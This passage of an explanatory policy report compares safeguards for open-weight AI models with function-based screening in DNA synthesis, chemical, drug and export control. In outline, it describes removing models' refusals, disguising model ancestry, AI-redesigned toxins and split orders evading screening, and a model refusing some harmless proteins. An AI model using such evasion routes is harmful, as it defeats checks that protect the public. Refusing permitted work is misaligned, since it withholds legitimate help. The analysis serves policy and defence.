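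A merged model, made by combining the weights of two models, is harder to trace. The *Witness Overlap* method can usually show that it descends from the family's original model, but not which models were merged. If only one of them had a restriction, the platform still wouldn't know which terms apply.

Someone can also deliberately hide a model's ancestry. Distillation trains a new model to imitate an existing one, so the copy may have similar abilities but entirely new weights. Rosati and colleagues showed for the *Deep Ignorance* models that different weights can give exactly the same answers, which could defeat a simple comparison of weights. People compress and merge models for convenience, so a method's success at tracing compressed or merged models is weak evidence that it would catch someone trying to avoid detection.

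Knowing which model an upload was derived from would help a platform choose which models to test. The platform could start with every descendant of a model that is unusually good at cyberattacks, whatever the uploaders named them. Ancestry doesn't show whether anyone removed a model's refusals, though, so the platform would still have to test the model's behaviour.

### Who is responsible after a modification?

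The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. According to Gomes, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification is significant. The indicative threshold is one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Removing refusals takes far less, so someone who strips a model of its safeguards wouldn't normally take on a provider's duties.

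Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot. A threshold based on computing power sensibly spares a bookshop the obligations of a company like Google, but it is a poor guide to safety because some of the most harmful changes are among those that need the least computing power. Gomes notes that companies deploying a modified model can still be liable under the EU's revised rules on defective products, and that anyone who causes foreseeable harm may face criminal or civil liability. Product liability gives a business a reason to test what it deploys, but does little about an anonymous uploader who sells nothing.

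The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor open weights after release. It encourages them to focus on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to later users, according to Özcan and colleagues. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services cover both open and closed models, but mainly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights. In the United States, CTC Sentinel reports, an executive order of June 2026 told agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. The review therefore happens before anyone outside the company has modified the weights.

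One way to divide responsibility is to ask who could have prevented the harm. *Responsibility follows control*, on the blog dri.es, observes that a developer controls training and release, while a repository controls the information it displays, its security checks and its access restrictions. A company that builds a product controls what the model can reach. Hadley wants legal obligations to extend along the supply chain to hosts. This seems more practical than pursuing the people who modify models, since a host has customers and income and can see every exchange. But a duty to screen would require the host to read, or at least process, conversations that users may consider private, and privacy is one reason people choose open-weight models.

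### Where blocked users go

Users blocked by one company can move to another or to private hardware, which is called displacement. In May 2025 Civitai, a platform for sharing image models, announced under pressure from payment processors that it would ban models of real people, and gave uploaders short notice. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised an archive and uploaded the models to Hugging Face, which ended up with more than 5,000. The notice was presumably meant to be fair to uploaders, but it also gave everyone time to make copies.

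The developer of a popular tool for removing refusals told NPR, in the WXXI News report, that he is already working to keep the tool available if platforms take down abliterated models.

Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards places where nobody can observe them. He cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These are examples of people getting around restrictions, but they don't measure how many give up. Suppose a host blocks 100 people who want to misuse a model, and 60 give up, 30 find a permissive host and 10 buy hardware. Misuse falls by 60 per cent, but the remaining 40 people become harder to observe. Whether that is an improvement depends on how dangerous those 40 are. If the most dangerous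 people are also the most persistent, harm will fall by much less than 60 per cent.

The number of blocked users who give up also depends on the size of the model. An eight-billion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. In 10a Labs' collection, 41 per cent of entries had between three and eight billion parameters. Blocking users of those models on a hosted service would achieve little, because they could run them on their own computers.

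The same compression, to half a byte per parameter, would still leave GLM-5.3 at about 377 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip commonly has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need five chips, or ten at one byte per parameter. Renting them at $4 an hour each would cost $20 to $40 an hour. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for any one token, which reduces computation but not memory, because all the parameters still have to be available.

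For the largest models, most people therefore need a host, or at least a company that rents out servers. A server company may not see the conversations, but it knows who is paying and can close the account. Customers of Abliteration.ai don't even need to rent a server, because they can use a modified GLM-5.3 in a web browser. Voluntary screening by the largest companies would leave a gap, because one permissive host can undo much of what stricter hosts achieve.

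Gomes proposes putting some of the control into chips, which could record training runs or limit unauthorised ones. He recognises that this would not affect hardware people already own. Anthropic's experiment with the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash also showed that dangerous ability does not always require the largest model.

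## How do other dual-use sectors screen by function?

A dual-use product has both peaceful and harmful uses. Governments and companies usually control such products with lists of known hazards, and some also consider what a product does or what the buyer wants it for. DNA synthesis is the closest parallel to a hosted AI model, because the customer must show the company the design before getting the product.

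### From an order to a delivery

A researcher who needs a gene can send its sequence to a synthesis company as a text file and receive the physical DNA by post. The sequence is a string of nucleotides, chemical units that come in four types. Each group of three nucleotides in a gene specifies one amino acid of a protein.

Before the company makes anything, its software compares the order with databases of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. Most orders are harmless and go ahead. A match doesn't prove that an order is dangerous, since harmful microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives. An expert therefore examines each flagged sequence and decides whether it is a "sequence of concern", one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

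In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, the DNA company executive Jason Gammack explains that when an ordered sequence raises concern, the company looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a sequence that the company would refuse to send to a private address. The company therefore can't decide from the sequence alone, even when everyone agrees on what it does.

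### Why resemblance works for natural sequences

Related organisms inherit their genes from a common ancestor, and mutations that ruin a useful protein tend to die out. Natural proteins that do the same job therefore often have similar sequences, and a new strain of a known pathogen will usually match an entry in the database. One measure of this similarity is sequence identity, the share of positions at which two aligned proteins have the same amino acid. If 180 of 200 positions match, the identity is 90 per cent.

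But a protein's function depends on its folded shape and on the chemistry at certain positions, so many of the other amino acids can change without much effect. Only some of these changes have arisen through evolution, and design software can search for others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes two harmless examples that other researchers tested in the laboratory. One AI model designed working lysozymes, a type of enzyme, with amino acid sequences as little as 31 per cent identical to those of natural ones. Another designed a working fluorescent protein with a sequence 58 per cent identical to that of the closest known one.

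A search based on similarity can miss a dangerous protein that someone has redesigned in this way, just as a search for an exact phrase would miss a sentence that expresses the same meaning in different words.

Resemblance also becomes less informative as databases grow. Chan and colleagues write that researchers keep adding sequences related to pathogens, and that this makes the dangerous ones harder to pick out in a search. If an order resembles fifty entries almost equally and only one of them is a controlled sequence, the best match is weak evidence of whether the order is dangerous.

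### Microsoft's test with redesigned proteins

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft, tested how well screening detects redesigned proteins. They used open-source AI software to produce variants of proteins of concern, with different sequences but possibly the same function, and ran them through screening tools that synthesis companies use (four tools, according to Chan and colleagues).

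Thousands of variants got past the screening, according to Microsoft's summary of the project. An earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that some of the tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. The team developed and deployed patches during the project, then tested again. In the end, the tools detected an average of 97 per cent of the variants that were more likely to work like the original protein.

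An average detection rate does not show how weak the weakest tool is. Four tools that detected 99, 99, 99 and 91 per cent of variants would also average 97 per cent, but an order usually goes through only one company's screening. A customer of the company with the weakest tool would have three times the average chance of getting a variant through.

The researchers used software to judge which variants were "likelier to work". They did not show in a laboratory that the variants functioned, and the predictions could be wrong in both directions. Suppose the software judges 100 of 1,000 variants likelier to work, and the tools catch 97 of them. If half of those 100 would actually fail, the threat is smaller than it seems. If 20 of the other 900 would work, the 97 per cent figure does not measure whether the tools catch them.

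Natalio Krasnogor, a professor of computing science and synthetic biology, says in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes* that the study did not consider whether anyone could make the proteins, and that getting from a sequence to a useful quantity of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. He still thinks the risk is serious, because most industry screening looks for the best match to a known sequence. I think this is a fair reading, because the study demonstrated a flaw in the screening and a way to repair it, but did not establish how many dangerous proteins could have evaded screening because of it.

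The variants also all started from known proteins of concern, so the people who wrote the patches knew what to look for. The 97 per cent figure doesn't apply to proteins that software designs from scratch for a harmful function, which might have no known original.

### Models that recognise particular functions

A protein of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰, so nobody can list all the dangerous ones. In May 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) posted a proposal for dealing with this on its website. In *Beyond Sequence Similarity*, Able, Alexanian and colleagues argue that functional proteins make up a small part of the possible sequences. These proteins have to obey physical and chemical constraints, which a model can learn.

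The proposal would keep the existing comparison with known hazards, because it works well on natural sequences, and add models that each recognise a particular function. An order would have to pass both checks.

Able and colleagues want to start with toxins, which they consider the most tractable. A toxin may do its harm through a single protein, and researchers can often measure that effect directly. Traits such as transmissibility are more complex because they can depend on many genes and on the host, so a model given one gene from one order may not have enough information to predict them. Able and colleagues would leave such traits until later, and would wait to predict function more generally until the models and the vocabulary for describing functions have matured.

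Secure research institutions would produce the training data and develop the models, and screening-tool makers and synthesis companies would use them. One reason for caution is that a model that recognises hazards could also help someone find them, which is why Chan and colleagues rate tools that predict biological risk as moderate to high risk.

It's harder to see where enough training data will come from. Able and colleagues call for more experiments on hazardous functions, because models need measurements that haven't been made yet, but those experiments can themselves be risky. The field also needs an agreed definition of a "function of concern". Many medicines block biological processes that a poison might also block, so a definition covering every such effect would flag a good deal of pharmaceutical research.

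### CRC-Screen and its error guarantee

In the same month, Hasan (2026) tried in *CRC-Screen* to combine several signals and limit the errors. He took 200 known toxins and 400 other proteins from UniProt, a public database. To imitate a new kind of hazard, he left out the toxins from one group of venomous animals, set up the screener with the rest, and tested whether it recognised the missing ones. He repeated this for ten groups.

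CRC-Screen calculates three signals between 0 and 1:

1. **Sequence similarity.** The software cuts each protein into overlapping runs of five amino acids. It divides the number of different runs that two proteins share by the number that occur in either. If each has 100 different runs and they share 20, the similarity is 20/180, or 0.11. The signal depends on the closest known toxin.
2. **The judgement of five language models.** Each reads the protein's database record, which includes its name, organism, keywords and a description of its function, and estimates how hazardous it is. The software drops the highest and lowest estimates and averages the other three.
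3. **Similarity of the descriptions.** Another model converts the record into a list of numbers, and the software compares this with clusters of records for known toxins by cosine similarity, the measure used earlier to compare model weights.

A formula combines the signals into a score S:

S = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + b

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the signals, w₁, w₂ and w₃ are their weights, and b is a constant. The weights can't be negative, so a stronger warning from one signal never lowers the score. For one snake toxin, z was 2.22, which gives a score of 0.90. The threshold in that test was 0.60, so the screener flagged the toxin.

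Hasan set the thresholds by a method called conformal risk control. It uses a separate set of n known toxins and picks the highest threshold that satisfies

(toxins missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest average miss rate that the operator will accept. With 55 toxins and α at 5 per cent, the threshold may miss one of them, since 2/56 is 3.6 per cent, but not two, since 3/56 is 5.4 per cent. If new toxins come from the same mix as those 55, the method guarantees an expected miss rate of no more than 5 per cent.

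In Hasan's tests the two sets don't come from the same mix, because he deliberately left out a whole group. He therefore takes the 5 per cent ceiling on the miss rate and adds an estimate of how far the two sets' scores differ, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The estimate ranged from 0.19 to 0.44, which raises the ceiling to between 24 and 49 per cent.

The observed results were far better than that. The table gives averages over the ten groups.

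| Signals used | Toxins missed | Harmless proteins flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence similarity only | 0 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Language models only | 0 per cent | 1.75 per cent |
| Similarity of descriptions only | 0.45 per cent | 6.85 per cent |
| Language models and descriptions | 0 per cent | 0 per cent |
| All three | 0 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

Sequence similarity did badly on its own because the missing toxins hardly resembled the others. Staying within the permitted miss rate required a threshold so low that the method flagged everything. Commercial screening would not necessarily do the same, because Hasan used a deliberately simple comparison. He could not test against companies' procedures because they don't publish them.

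The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem because each group had only 5 to 29 toxins. A screener that missed 30 per cent of toxins would still have a 17 per cent chance of catching all five in the smallest group (0.7⁵). Hasan also acknowledges that his estimate of the difference between the sets is a rough approximation, not an upper limit, so the ceiling of 24 to 49 per cent is not strictly guaranteed.

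He concludes that the shortage of calibration data limits such guarantees more than the algorithms do. With 55 toxins, the lowest miss rate any threshold can guarantee is 1/56, or about 1.8 per cent. Guaranteeing 0.1 per cent would need at least 999 toxins, and UniProt has about 6,000 reviewed ones. But adding toxins from familiar groups wouldn't necessarily make the calibration data more like an unfamiliar group, and that difference accounts for most of the limit.

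A bigger problem is that the two effective signals took their information about function from descriptions that experts had already written. The best result in the table doesn't use the protein's sequence at all. Hasan's toxin label is itself a UniProt keyword, so unless he removed it from the records first, the answer could have been in the language models' input. Even without the keyword, the description of a known toxin would often reveal that it is one.

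A newly designed protein has no expert description, so the company would have to either write one, which requires knowing the protein's function, or accept the customer's. Hasan excludes attempts to deceive the screener from his tests. CRC-Screen usefully demonstrates how to choose a threshold and state its limits, but it doesn't work out the function of a sequence that nobody has described, which is what Able and colleagues propose.

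### Problems that a better classifier doesn't solve

Chan and colleagues describe a study by Edison and colleagues, who found that customers could get around screening by dividing a hazardous sequence among several orders or companies. Chan and colleagues attribute this to screening by resemblance instead of function, but I don't think switching methods would be enough. Part of a gene may have no function of its own, so a model that predicts function may have even less to go on than one that looks for matching sequences. Someone has to connect the orders before screening them, because a company can only judge what it sees.

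That would require companies to share information about their customers' designs, which are often trade secrets. A system called SecureDNA partly addresses this problem by comparing an order with a database of hazards without revealing the order to the database's owner or the database to the customer. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could also keep shared logs to detect split orders and repeated suspicious activity.

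Even the most accurate screening tool helps only if companies run it. Many companies follow a common protocol through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, but Gammack calls this largely an honour system. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may attract customers from those that screen. Gammack's own company screens and would benefit from a law that imposed the same costs on its competitors, but he could still be right about the incentive.

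Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Its plan, described in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026), also aims for 90 per cent of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. If both targets were exactly met and the second applied to the companies that screen, 72 per cent of all suppliers would screen and pass the test. An attacker would need only one supplier from the other 28 per cent, which may be why the plan also aims to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers would let an order through.

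Benchtop synthesizers make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so an outside company may never see the design. The manufacturer can build a check into the machine, but the owner might tamper with it. Monrad and colleagues write that their plan requires securing these machines and that, as far as they know, nobody works on this full-time.

Progress in assembling DNA from short pieces makes this more pressing. Monrad and colleagues now consider it insufficient to screen only gene-length orders, and they are working on ways to screen ever shorter ones. Shorter orders are harder to judge because 50 nucleotides cover only 16 complete amino acids, and shorter stretches match other sequences by chance more often.

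### Screening rules in the United States

The US government first issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010 and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). A framework published in April 2024 then required researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that follow its rules, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. In May 2025, an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, which left its future unclear.

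The framework was due to change on 13 October 2026. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, one change was that suppliers were to make efforts to screen for additional sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they did not come from a regulated organism. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, described this as a shift from screening by resemblance to screening by function. He noted that the promised guidance had not appeared eleven days before the change was due.

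The "known to contribute" test uses function to decide which sequences belong on the list, but a company could still search for them by resemblance. That search could miss a redesigned protein that has a listed function but a new sequence.

The White House replaced the framework on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarises the new policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biosecurity.) People and organisations that receive federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must:

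- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a tool that NIST has verified
- verify their customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

NIST will set the standards, test the tools and suppliers, and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. Its decisions will therefore largely determine how much the American system relies on function. A benchtop machine can't run a job unless a verified screener has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. After a violation, a researcher's institution can lose its funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

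The policy doesn't cover laboratories, companies or individuals without federal funding. Suppliers may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to. 王 (2026) reports further objections from American biosecurity experts in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, and that the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to take back old ones. She adds that people can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. Esvelt still welcomes the policy because it will make misuse harder. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, though he doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work.

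National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. The House has its own bill, and NTI wants Congress to merge the two and NIST to test screening tools against AI-designed sequences. Until a law passes, a later administration can change the November policy without Congress.

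### Britain and the European Union

The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would impose screening duties on suppliers of synthetic DNA. Such a proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states agree to it.

Foreign suppliers may adopt American standards before their own governments require them to. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that conditions on access to the US market could spread screening through economic incentives instead of diplomacy. This seems plausible for a company with many American university customers. The conditions would have little effect on a supplier that sells only in its own country, and an attacker might prefer such a supplier.

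### Chemical weapons: a definition by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by their effects and intended use rather than by a list. It counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection, and the type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. The convention considers a chemical toxic if its chemical action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Governments and inspectors use the convention's lists, called schedules, to determine which chemicals need routine declarations and checks.

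The definition therefore covers substances that nobody had thought of when diplomats wrote the treaty. In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent that was not on the treaty's schedules. The treaty still prohibited this use, and its members added the relevant families of chemicals to the schedules the following year. AI makes such coverage more valuable. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules, and it generated tens of thousands within hours, some of them new.

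The drawback is that inspectors can't measure a purpose. They can establish that a factory holds ten tonnes of a listed chemical and declared only one, but if it's an unlisted industrial chemical, they have to work out what it's for. The requirement about quantities gives them something to check, because the owner of a plant that needs one tonne a year has to explain the other nine. But an owner with a large legitimate business will have an explanation for almost any quantity.

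### Drug laws: structure and effect

Drug laws face a similar problem, because a chemist can slightly alter a banned drug to make one that isn't listed. The US Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 deals with this by treating some unlisted substances as banned drugs if someone intends them for human consumption. Courts have generally required the substance to have a chemical structure substantially similar to that of a drug on one of the two strictest lists. They have also required that it have a substantially similar or greater effect on the nervous system, or that the seller claim or intend it to have one.

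Requiring similarity in both structure and effect makes the drug law narrower than a test of effect alone. Caffeine, for example, isn't banned merely because some banned drugs are also stimulants. The law also misses substances with a familiar effect but an entirely new structure, just as DNA screening can miss sequences that encode redesigned proteins.

"Substantially similar" has no precise scientific meaning, so chemists can disagree about it in good faith. In 1992, a federal court in Colorado found the law too vague to apply to one substance after hearing conflicting expert opinions about its structure. A seller can look up whether a drug is listed, but may not learn whether a substance is an analogue until a jury decides. The Supreme Court reduced this unfairness in 2015 by requiring prosecutors to prove the defendant knew either that the substance was controlled or which features made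 it an analogue. This requirement protects honest sellers but also makes convictions harder.

Britain went further with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which covers substances by their effect on the mind, whatever their chemical structure. It therefore has to exempt alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, medicines and food. A definition by effect is so broad that what the law covers depends largely on the exceptions, which someone has to write in advance.

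### Export rules: what the exporter knows

Export controls begin with lists of goods and technologies that need a licence. The United States and the European Union also have catch-all controls, which can require a licence for an unlisted item because of its intended use. An ordinary pump may need no licence if it's going to a dairy, but an exporter who learns that the buyer wants it for a chemical weapons programme has to apply for one. The government can also tell an exporter that a particular sale needs a licence, which allows the government to act on intelligence that the company doesn't have.

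These controls can cover almost any product without restricting the whole trade in it. But they depend on what the exporter knows, and a buyer who lies well may give the exporter no reason for suspicion. American rules are meant to prevent deliberate ignorance, so they treat an exporter who is aware that a prohibited use is highly probable as knowing about it. An exporter can't ignore the warning signs when a buyer has no plausible need for the pump, refuses to say where it will go and offers to pay in cash.

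The exporter therefore has to judge the buyer as well as the product, and two careful companies may reach different conclusions about the same sale. A customs officer who opens the crate has even less information, because the pump looks the same whether it is going to a dairy or a weapons factory.

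## Which parts of function-based screening could work for AI outputs?

A host that screens AI answers by function has to decide what each answer would enable someone to do. A DNA company makes the same kind of decision about an order, but it has better evidence and more time, and it can usually check the customer's identity.

### DNA orders and AI outputs compared

| | DNA order | AI output |
|---|---|---|
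| Item checked | A sequence written in four letters, complete before the company makes anything | Prose, code, a biological design or a mixture, which the user often reads while the model is still generating it |
| Definition of hazard | Lists of known pathogens and toxins; experts are still working out which functions to add | Each operator's own policy |
| Evidence for function | Resemblance to known proteins, predicted structure and binding, laboratory measurements for some proteins | The same predictions for a biological design, a test run for code, somebody's judgement for prose |
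| Chokepoint | The synthesis company, or the manufacturer of a benchtop machine | The host, if there is one |
| Customer's identity | The company can check the person, the institution and the purpose | Often only an account and a payment method; nothing on a private computer |
| Cost of a false alarm | An expert's time and a late delivery | A withheld answer, and perhaps a reviewer reading a private conversation |

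DNA screening is furthest ahead in defining the hazard. NIST sent a blinded set of test sequences to the developers of several screening tools. According to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening*, every tool had a sensitivity above 95 per cent and an accuracy above 97 per cent. The remaining disagreements were largely cases where one tool differed from the others, and the researchers could trace them to differences in method or in the definition of a sequence of concern.

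AI companies have no equally settled standard for what their models should answer. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* sorts biology prompts into those a model should always answer, those it should answer only for verified researchers, and those it should refuse. On the prompts that the general public shouldn't get answers to, the highest and lowest results among 52 models were more than 90 percentage points apart. The benchmark also sorts prompts rather than answers, so it can't show whether a particular answer would help anyone.

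False alarms are expensive in both fields. *Safety by design* points out that making DNA has become cheaper but screening it has not. The problem is worse for a model host because a single answer brings in little money. If a reviewer earned $60 an hour, a five-minute review would cost $5, probably more than the host earns from the whole conversation.

### Judging an answer by what it makes possible

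Judging text by function means asking which step of a harmful task it makes possible, whatever its wording or topic. With the book model, the harm is that a reader learns the ending. "Notice who waters the roses" could be enough for a reader to identify the gardener as the murderer, even though it names nobody and mentions no crime. "The gardener, the doctor and the widow all had reasons to murder Sir Henry" mentions both a murder and the culprit, but doesn't reveal which of the three did it.

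Abel and colleagues narrow the equivalent question about DNA to make it manageable. A screening tool checks whether it can confidently exclude one particular harmful function, rather than working out everything a protein does. If the function seems likely, or the tool can't exclude it, an expert reviews the order.

A host could ask similarly narrow questions about text. It would divide a harmful task into steps, identify the ones that few people can complete without help, and check whether an answer would enable someone to complete any of them. A history of an epidemic would pass this check even if it used alarming words, but an explanation of why an experiment keeps failing might not, even if it looked routine.

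The host would need many such questions, and each would add false alarms. Abel and colleagues warn that the trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms may get worse when screening relies on many separate models. If a host ran 50 independent checks and each wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless answers, together they would flag about 4.9 per cent of harmless answers (1 − 0.999⁵⁰).

The effect of a text also depends on the reader. A paragraph that tells a virologist nothing new may help a biology graduate solve a problem and be useless to a beginner. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, however, access to models from mid-2025 didn't significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. A host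 therefore has to decide which reader it is worried about and establish what that reader could find elsewhere before it can judge what an answer makes possible.

### A trial on research abstracts

In May 2026, Sharma, Singh and colleagues published *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, an attempt to score scientific writing by its possible harmful effects. They used only the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a website where biologists share work before peer review.

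A keyword filter kept 2,361 papers, or 4.5 per cent. The researchers took the 1,000 most recent and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score each one from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine of the criteria came from American rules on dual-use research of concern, and three from rules on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The researchers devised the other five to capture practical details such as production methods. The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The researchers flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion reached 3.

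This flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers. If those 1,000 are typical of everything the keyword filter kept, the two stages together would flag about 1 per cent of the whole collection. The method also flagged a 2026 paper, scored separately, on how bat coronaviruses spread to other species, which is a legitimate public health question. The method is meant to measure what a text contains, whatever its authors intended.

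Sharma and colleagues also scored 500 papers that the keyword filter had rejected and 500 from a server that mostly covers other sciences. The rejected papers averaged 0.020 and those from the other server averaged 0.001, compared with 1.162 for the 1,000 selected papers. The model can evidently distinguish relevant biology papers from irrelevant ones, but distinguishing hazardous virology papers from harmless ones is much harder.

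Repeated scoring gave less consistent results than a screening system would need. The researchers measured agreement between the three runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A common rule is to rely on scores only when alpha is at least 0.80, and to draw only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.67 and 0.80. GPT-4.1's alpha was at least 0.67 on eight criteria but never reached 0.80. Its lowest values, 0.33 and 0.40, were for two of the criteria on practical detail, which seem most relevant to what a text would help someone do.

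The choice of model mattered even more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the selected papers an average score of 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's. A threshold of 3 therefore means something different for each model. The study has no large-scale comparison with human experts, so it doesn't show which model's scores are more accurate. The paper also calls one criterion "Altered Host Range" in one place and "Enhanced Transmissibility" in another, though these are different properties.

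The two-stage design still looks useful for choosing which papers an expert should read first, one of the uses Sharma and colleagues suggest, but it doesn't yet justify automatic blocking. Abstracts are also easier to screen than chatbot answers in some ways, since they are short, complete and written in a standard form by people who aren't trying to evade a filter.

### Biological designs, code and advice

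How far a host can test function depends on what the model produces.

When the output is a DNA or protein sequence, the host can run the same screening tools as a synthesis company. If the host misses a hazardous design, the company can still catch it when the user orders the DNA. Chan and colleagues call synthesis the natural place for a safeguard, because that is where a digital sequence becomes a physical molecule. If the host caught 60 per cent of hazardous designs, the company caught 90 per cent, and their errors were independent, together they would miss 4 per cent. Someone who runs an open-weight design model at home would avoid the host's check but still face the company's, which would miss 10 per cent.

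Those figures hold only if the company can recognise the hazard from the sequence. Knowing how the customer arrived at the design would help, and *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) lists checking design logs before synthesis as a priority. In *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) propose signed records that would follow a design from tool to tool and reveal any tampering. They say the technical components are mature. The greater obstacles are that nobody governs the shared infrastructure, the burden would fall unevenly on researchers, and institutions have limited capacity to review the records. A missing record would be little reason for suspicion until most legitimate designs came with one.

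The host can sometimes test code directly by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and recording which files it changes and which addresses it tries to contact. If the program is supposed to exploit a flaw, the host can try it on a copy of the vulnerable software. The cybersecurity benchmarks described earlier already count working attacks this way.

A sandbox shows only what a program did during the test, and a malicious program may wait for a certain date or do nothing until it finds its intended target. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will finish, and similar limits apply to most questions about what programs do. The host may also receive only a fragment that doesn't run by itself. Even a perfect test wouldn't separate attackers from defenders, because defenders also need working attacks to check their repairs. Unlike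 a biological design, code doesn't have to pass through a supplier before someone can use it.

Dangerous advice in prose has no comparable test. The developer of the book model could give an answer to a second model that hasn't read the novel and ask it to name the murderer. This works because the right answer is known and guessing it harms nobody. Testing instructions for a dangerous experiment in the same way would require somebody to carry them out. Trials with human participants can measure how much a model helps with safer laboratory tasks, but they take far too long to run on each answer.

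The host therefore has to rely on an expert's opinion or a model's prediction of it. This may still work better than searching for forbidden words, but it doesn't measure function the way a toxicity test does.

### BioFirewall, a check at the design stage

*BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a program that would check plans for editing the human genome, such as those for gene therapy, before they reach a synthesis company. A synthesis company sees only the DNA in the order. The program would also check where in the genome the DNA would go, the type and size of the edit, and whether children could inherit it. The location matters because early gene therapies caused leukaemia in some patients by inserting DNA near genes that can drive cancer.

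The program discards any explanatory text and judges only the plan's structured fields. It allows the plan, flags it for review or refuses it, and issues a signed record of the decision. The next tool can require this record before it sends an order. Verified users can get a flagged plan released after review, but nobody can get a refused plan released, whatever their level of access.

The main test evaluated a classifier that screens the proteins a plan would introduce. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues used 482 toxin proteins as safe substitutes for the agents of concern, along with 362 harmless proteins. The classifier detected 72 per cent of the toxins and wrongly flagged 1.1 per cent of the harmless proteins. A search for similar sequences detected 21 per cent of the toxins at the same false-alarm rate. The 72 per cent figure has a wide 95 per cent confidence interval, from 43 to 89 per cent,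 because only four harmless proteins set the threshold.

The classifier that achieved this result isn't connected to the released program, which uses a smaller model and a simpler comparison. It is also unclear how much the classifier recognises function. A crude test that looked only at how often each amino acid occurs detected 56 per cent of the toxins. When the researchers trained a version of the classifier to ignore those frequencies, it detected 54 per cent. They therefore claim that the classifier responds to function when it ranks proteins, but not at the threshold it would use to make decisions.

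General language models did worse than the specialised classifier on the same proteins. Claude Haiku 4.5 allowed all 482 toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to assess 76 per cent of the toxins and 7 per cent of the harmless proteins. If refusals count as alarms, it caught 83 per cent of the toxins with a false-alarm rate of 8 per cent. The specialised classifier caught 99 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. A host shouldn't assume that a model that can discuss biology fluently can also screen a sequence.

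The researchers tested other parts of the program more narrowly:

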